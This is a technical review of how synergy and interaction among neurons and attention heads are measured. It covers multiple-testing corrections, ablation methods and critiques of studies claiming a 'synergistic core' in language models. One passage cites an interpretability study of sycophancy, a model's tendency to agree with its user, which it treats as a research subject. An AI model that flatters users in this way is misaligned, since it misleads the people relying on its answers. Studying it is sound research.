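The two standard remedies are the Bonferroni correction and controlling the false discovery rate. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false find unlikely. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict and limits the expected share of finds that are false, here to 10%. The table assumes about 800 real finds in each case.

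| Rule | Threshold for *p* | Standard errors from zero | Expected false finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.001 | 3.3 | 102,750 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | About 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 | About 90 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.2 | 0.05 |

The Bonferroni correction requires fewer prompts than one might expect. To keep detecting 80% of pairs with the same effect size, the researcher needs about three times as many prompts as for the uncorrected test. However, such small *p*-values are reliable only if the averages follow a normal distribution far into its tails, and a few unusual prompts can make the averages deviate from it.

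A two-stage search is usually safer. The researcher uses one set of prompts to choose 1,000 pairs, then tests only those pairs on a new set. The Bonferroni threshold is then 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 4.1 standard errors, so the test relies on less extreme tails. The first stage can use any score that is quick to compute, but pairs that the score misses are never tested.

A search should also set a minimum interaction size, for example 5% of the whole group's effect, rather than rely on statistical significance alone. Most pairs in a trained network probably interact a little, so with enough prompts nearly all of them would be statistically significant.

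### Choosing a method

The table gives rough budgets for one prompt or one fixed set of prompts. The boundaries depend on the speed of the model.

| Neurons | Runs | Method | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 | Up to 4,096 | Every subset | Nothing within the group |
| 13–30 | 2,000–10,000 | KernelSHAP-IQ, or ProxySHAP with its correction | Rare contexts and high-order effects |
| 30–100 | 1,000–10,000 | Singles and pairs from both the intact and the ablated end | Effects that need about half the group |
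| 30–100 | 2,000–10,000 | ProxySPEX, or ProxySHAP without its correction | XOR and other non-hierarchical effects |
| 100–1,000 | 5,000–80,000 | ProxySHAP without its correction | The same, and weak interactions |
| A whole layer | One calculation or run per neuron, then exact tests | Derivatives, aligned effects or shared prompts | Backups and XOR pairs |

If the goal is only to find the most important neurons in a large network, random orders with early stopping are enough. For a claim about synergy or redundancy, reducing the candidates to 12 or fewer and testing every subset is usually better than estimating interactions among hundreds.

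## Testing whether measured synergy predicts what the network does

Measuring synergy from recordings takes far fewer runs than ablating every pair of units, so it would be a convenient way to find units that work together, but only if recorded synergy matches the effects of ablation. In principle, the two can differ in either direction. In the main published tests, removing the units with the highest synergy scores does more damage than removing units at random, but the tests do not show that synergy is the reason.

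### How recordings and ablation can disagree

Neurons A and B in the opening example have one bit of synergy about the label "odd", but they do not interact, because nothing later in the network uses their joint code. Synergy can also occur without interaction when the network does use both neurons. When a later activation is the sum of two Gaussian neurons and noise, MMI gives 0.79 bits of synergy, although the two neurons' effects are additive.

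In the opposite case, the recordings show pure redundancy even though the next neuron turns on only when both inputs are on. Let A and B be copies, both on (1) or both off (0) with equal probability, and let the next neuron compute ReLU(A + B − 1). An observer can tell this neuron's state from either A or B, because all three are always on or off together. But zeroing either A or B while both are on gives ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The dividend is +1, as in an AND pattern.

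This happens because recordings cover only the states that the network enters by itself. A is never on while B is off, so the recordings contain no evidence about what the next neuron would do in that state. Ablation creates that state, so we can measure how the next neuron responds.

Papers also use the word "synergistic" inconsistently. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), applies it to two pairs of attention heads because ablating both heads did 1.74 and 1.43 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. More-than-additive damage usually suggests that the heads back each other up, which is closer to redundancy. If the damage was measured in KL divergence, as in the study's single-head results, these ratios may not indicate any interaction, because two equal shifts of the logits in the same direction produce a ratio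 of about 2 even without one.

### A matched comparison

A fair test of a synergy score has four steps:

1. Score the units on one set of prompts, and use different prompts for the ablations.
2. Ablate the highest-scoring units, either together or one after another in order of score.
3. Do the same with random units and with the most redundant units. Each comparison group should have the same number of units in every layer as the high-synergy group, and its members should do similar damage when ablated singly.
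4. For each group, subtract the sum of the single damages from the joint damage.

Matching by layer controls for the possibility that some layers may be more important than others, regardless of their synergy. It also matters to match by the effect of ablating each unit alone, because a score that only finds important units adds nothing to a ranking by single ablation, which is easier to interpret.

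The second kind of matching can remove part of a real effect. In an AND pattern, ablating any one unit removes the group's whole contribution, so synergistic units should have large effects when ablated individually. Reporting the comparison with and without this match is therefore worthwhile.

Only the last step measures interaction. As before, a negative difference suggests units that depend on one another, and a positive one suggests backups.

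A stricter test would check, for each pair of neurons, whether recorded synergy predicts the interaction measured by ablation. None of the studies below does this.

### Networks with ten neurons per layer

Proca and colleagues ran an early test on actual neurons in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, first released in 2022 and published in 2024. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons to compute either the XOR of two inputs or a copy of the first input. They sorted activations into three bins and measured MMI synergy with the joint state of the next layer as the target. Each neuron's score was its average synergy with the other neurons in its layer, as a share of the total information.

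They then zeroed neurons one after another, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Across 20 networks per condition, removing the most synergistic neurons first lowered accuracy more, especially for XOR.

Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons, significantly raised redundancy for both tasks (*p* < 0.001). Copy networks trained with half their neurons dropped at a time could lose more than half of their neurons, starting with the most synergistic, before accuracy fell. The XOR networks remained sensitive to the loss of synergistic neurons.

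The study also measured how synergy changed with the task:

| Comparison | Change in synergy |
|---|---|
| Agents in a simulated arena move from two-input to three-input XOR | Rises (*p* < 0.01, 20 networks) |
| The same agents face a longer path to the reward | No significant change |
| Recurrent networks learn two decision tasks with different input channels instead of the same one | Higher (*p* < 0.0001, 60 networks) |

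In the last comparison, the networks alternated between both tasks during training. When they instead learned tasks with different channels one after the other, they partly forgot the first task and had less synergy. Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy supports integrating several sources of information, and that adding tasks raises synergy only if the tasks require such integration.

That conclusion depends on the choice of measure. The team says a network can handle two tasks with separate specialised neurons, which they associate with unique information, or with shared neurons, which they associate with synergy. The two measures they used, MMI and I_min, can't reliably tell these apart, because both attribute synergy to neurons that code unrelated things, as in the two-bit copy. A network with one specialised neuron per input channel could therefore score higher on synergy than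 a single-channel network, even if it integrates nothing.

The ablation result also has a simple alternative explanation. Under MMI, a neuron with constant activation has zero synergy with every other neuron. ReLU networks often contain neurons that output zero on every input, and zeroing one of these changes nothing. Removing the least synergistic neurons first may therefore mean removing the inactive ones first. The study did not match neurons by single effect, which would have ruled out this explanation.

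Proca and colleagues offer three explanations: synergistic neurons may hold more information in total, the task may require that information, or the information may be easier to disrupt. They leave it to later work to distinguish between these explanations.

### The synergistic core of language models

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, by Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), is the best-known study at a larger scale. The team analyses attention heads or experts rather than neurons, and lists the layers of neurons as future work.

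Each model generated a 100-token response to each of 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories that range from correcting grammar to writing dialogue. Recording the length (the L2 norm) of each head's output vector at every token gave a series of 100 numbers per head for each prompt.

For each pair of heads, they measured how well the two current norms predict the next two:

$$I(X^1_t,X^2_t;\;X^1_{t+1},X^2_{t+1}).$$

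Integrated information decomposition, an extension of PID to changes over time, splits this quantity into 16 atoms. Each atom describes how information is held now and one token later. For example, information that is unique to one head now may be redundant across both at the next token. The team used only two atoms, one for information that is synergistic at both times and one for information that is redundant at both times.

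They averaged these two values over all the pairs that include a given head. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other. A high result means a head's pairings are more synergistic than redundant, relative to other heads in the same model.

Middle layers ranked as the most synergistic in every model family, and early and late layers as the most redundant. The team calls these middle layers a synergistic core, after a similar pattern that Luppi and colleagues found in the human brain. The table lists the main experiments.

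| Experiment | Units | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy by layer | Heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3; experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite | Early and late layers | Middle layers most synergistic |
| Synergy during training | Heads in Pythia-1B | Earlier checkpoints | No such pattern at first; it emerges gradually |
| Ablation in order of synergy | Heads in three models; experts in DeepSeek | Five random orders | Output changes more |
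| Noise in the top 25% | Heads or experts | Random and redundant units | Accuracy on mathematics falls most |
| Reinforcement learning on the top 50% | Heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Random and redundant halves | Larger improvement |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the top 50% | Heads in the same model | Random and redundant halves | No significant difference |

For the ablation test, the team fed the intact model's response to the ablated model and averaged the KL divergence between the two models' predictions over all tokens. Both models predict from the same text, so an early difference cannot be amplified by the models going on to write different sentences.

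The ranking separated more important units from less important ones in more than one architecture. It was computed from 60 prompts without any ablation, so it could be useful, for example in choosing what to prune. It is much less certain that the ranking identifies units that integrate information.

### What the synergy score can detect

A norm measures a vector's length but not its direction. A name-mover head could copy "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another with equal norms, and the recordings would then contain no information about which name it copied. This study also takes the norm before applying the matrix that writes the head's output into the residual stream, so the norm doesn't directly measure how much the head writes. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification.

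The scores measure how well norms predict later norms, not how well they predict the next token or the correct answer, so a pair could score high because of a repeating pattern in the text, such as regular punctuation, that has little to do with the task.

The redundancy measure may matter even more. The study's methods section gives the formula for I_min, but Riedl and Rosas, one of whom also worked on the study, describe its redundancy measure as MMI. For two sources, MMI defines the redundancy between a way of holding information now and a way of holding it later as the smallest mutual information between the groups involved:

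$$I_\cap(\alpha\to\beta)=\min_{A\in\alpha,\;B\in\beta} I(X^A_t;\,X^B_{t+1}).$$

Suppose two heads have unrelated norms. Each head's norm has a correlation of 0.6 with its own next value, which for Gaussian variables is 0.32 bits of mutual information. The pair therefore gives 0.64 bits about its joint future, and MMI assigns 0.32 bits of that to synergy, as it does with unrelated neurons.

The time-lagged version then repeats the subtraction for the future. It starts with the synergy about the joint future, subtracts the synergy about each head's future separately, and adds back the synergy about both futures at once. The middle terms are zero, because each head predicts its own future as well as the pair does. The last term is 0.32 bits, because the pair predicts either future by that amount but neither head alone predicts both:

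$$0.32-0-0+0.32=0.64\ \text{bits}.$$

MMI thus classifies an amount equal to all the predictive information as persistent synergy, although the heads are unrelated. (Other atoms are also nonzero, but they cancel out.) The table compares this pair with two others. The last row shows true synergy, where each head's norm is either high or low and only whether the two norms match helps predict the future.

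| Pair of heads | Total (bits) | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical norms | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Unrelated norms | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Only the match between norms is predictive | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

Unrelated heads and synergistic heads get the same score. The middle layers could therefore rank highest because their heads vary independently, while norms in the early and late layers rise and fall together. That ranking would be evidence of specialisation but not of integration.

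A shuffled comparison could help decide between these explanations. Pairing one head's norms with another head's norms from a different prompt preserves how well each head's norms predict themselves but removes any relation between the two heads. If the synergy remained, it could not come from the heads working together. The paper reports no such comparison.

Averaging over pairs makes the problem worse. In a model with 1,000 heads, a head's score is the mean over its 999 pairs. One partner with 0.5 bits of true synergy raises that mean by only 0.0005 bits, while a head that is unrelated to almost everything gets a little measured synergy from nearly every pair. The average also cannot detect synergy that requires three or more heads.

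The pattern is absent early in Pythia's training, so the architecture alone does not produce it. But this result does not resolve the question, because a network that learned to specialise its heads would also develop the pattern gradually. The published curves are scaled to run from 0 to 1 in each model, so they show where synergy is relatively high but not how much there is.

### Depth and the choice of control

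The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so ablating them first removes many heads from the same few layers, while the random control spreads the losses over the whole network. The difference in damage could therefore reflect the importance of the middle layers, or the loss of most of a layer's heads at once, rather than synergy. The study has no control matched by layer or by the effect of ablating each head alone.

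The direction of this bias is not obvious. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers removed middle layers with little loss of performance. If middle layers are easy to remove, depth would bias the comparison against their result. They suggest that those studies used tasks that need little integration.

The noise test does include a redundant group, but it has another possible confound, the size of each head's output. The team added noise to the weights that each head uses to form its query and to write its output. Noise in the output weights is multiplied by the head's output, so the same noise has a larger effect on a head with larger outputs. The paper does not mention adjusting for this.

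Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) addressed some of these points in a follow-up, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, which used the same norms and the same two atoms on ten school mathematics questions. They called persistent synergy "composition" and persistent redundancy "preservation", and scored each head by the difference between them. High-scoring heads were again most common away from the outermost layers in four models from the Qwen and Llama families and, less clearly, in Gemma 3.

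They ablated heads in three orders: highest score first, lowest score first, and random. Accuracy fell fastest when they removed the highest-scoring heads first and slowest when they removed the lowest-scoring first, a trend they report for all five models. They left the first and last layers out of the ablations, so those layers cannot explain the difference.

The remaining heads were still not matched by layer. In a separate experiment that did not use the synergy ranking, Zhang and colleagues skipped whole layers and found that losing a middle layer generally disturbed later layers most. This suggests that depth alone could explain part of the damage. The best evidence against that explanation comes from Llama-3.1-8B, where high- and low-scoring heads alternate across the intermediate layers. The two groups should therefore differ less in depth there, but the order of the ablation curves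 was the same.

The follow-up also tested whether middle layers represent abstract rules. It used sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern with different words. Linear probes trained on one vocabulary and tested on the other recognised the rule most accurately from the middle layers' updates. However, this evidence concerns whole layers, so it doesn't show that the high-scoring heads in a layer represent the rule any more than the low-scoring ones do.

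The objections to the score also apply here. The method used MMI with a Gaussian estimator, which detects only linear relationships between the norms. In the table above, it would give 0.64 bits to the unrelated heads and zero to the pair with true synergy, so two unrelated heads that only preserve their own norms would get a high "composition" score.

Zhang and colleagues also scored whole layers of neurons, using the norm of each layer's update. With these norms alone, the change from preservation to composition was more gradual. This is the closest either study comes to scoring individual neurons, but it still reduces each layer to a single number per token.

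### Gains from reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning can also test whether changing the synergistic heads can improve a model. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues updated only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five training runs for each choice of heads. In reinforcement learning with eight attempts per step, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, with an effect size (Hedges' *g*) of about 1.4 over a random half and 5.0 over the redundant half.

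Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. Runs that start from the same model often end close together, so *g* can be large even when the gain in accuracy is modest. The values here show a consistent difference that may still be small in practice.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, produced no significant difference. The team argues that supervised training encourages memorisation, which can happen anywhere in the network, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation, which depends on the core. But the training data also differed, since supervised fine-tuning used a large set of worked solutions and reinforcement learning used the benchmark's own training problems. With only five runs per group, the supervised test could also have missed a small difference.

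Depth is again an alternative explanation. The synergistic half contains more heads from the middle layers, and those layers may respond better to reinforcement learning for other reasons. Training high- and low-scoring heads from the same layers would test this.

### Information decomposition as a common standard

Riedl and Rosas argue that the field needs one definition of synergy because the word has too many meanings. In interpretability, it can mean interaction effects between heads. In research on groups of AI agents, it can mean gains over independent agents, and in studies of people using AI, it can mean several kinds of benefit. They say that without a shared criterion, researchers cannot compare claims about synergy or even properly disagree about them.

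A recent example supports their complaint. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) studies models that take both images and text. It uses counterfactual inputs to estimate how much visual and language information each head holds. It calls heads with very little of either "redundant" and the rest "synergy heads". Under PID, a head with no information is not redundant, and a head can hold plenty of information without any synergy.

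Riedl and Rosas propose PID as the common framework. A system would count as emergent only if its parts hold synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. Anyone claiming emergence would have to name the parts, the target, the timescale and the redundancy measure.

They consider the objection that simpler measures would do. They agree that researchers need not compute a full PID and accept O-information as a practical summary. But they argue that simpler measures mix redundancy with synergy, so researchers need the distinction to interpret them. Another objection is that neural networks, groups of agents and human–AI teams are different phenomena. They reply that this is an empirical question, and that the framework is valuable if findings at one level predict findings at another.

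More synergy does not always mean better performance. In an experiment by Riedl, ten language-model agents each proposed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their combination did (*p* = 0.014). The agents needed both different roles and a shared direction.

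One testable prediction is that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy. If so, the O-information of a network's hidden activations should turn from positive to negative as accuracy on new examples jumps. The modular-addition experiments by Clauw and colleagues partly support this. In the clothing classifier that Pomarico and colleagues studied, O-information rose as accuracy improved, although they measured output scores instead of hidden activations.

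Their practical guidelines are stricter than the studies they cite. They distinguish synergy in observations from synergy under intervention, and they state that a high-order pattern in behaviour does not imply a high-order mechanism. They require a null model and an ablation test for rankings built from pairs. They also ask researchers to check their method on simple patterns with known answers, including one for which MMI and BROJA give different results, and to repeat the analysis with a second measure that could give a different result from the first.

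By these standards, the evidence for the synergistic core is incomplete. Riedl and Rosas describe the core as causally necessary for tasks that require integration, and cite the comparison between synergistic and redundant heads. That comparison shows that the highly ranked heads matter, but attributing the damage to synergy would also require the shuffled comparison and controls matched by layer and single effect.

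PID is therefore easier to justify as a shared vocabulary than as a standard measurement. Shared terms would have prevented some of the confusion above, but the results would still depend on the choice of redundancy measure.

Researchers would still need the causal measures if they applied PID to interventions. They could randomly ablate each of two neurons or leave it intact, and treat these on-off choices as the sources and the output as the target. Any synergy would then describe the effects of the interventions. However, AND and OR would have identical PID atoms, whereas an interaction index gives them opposite signs.
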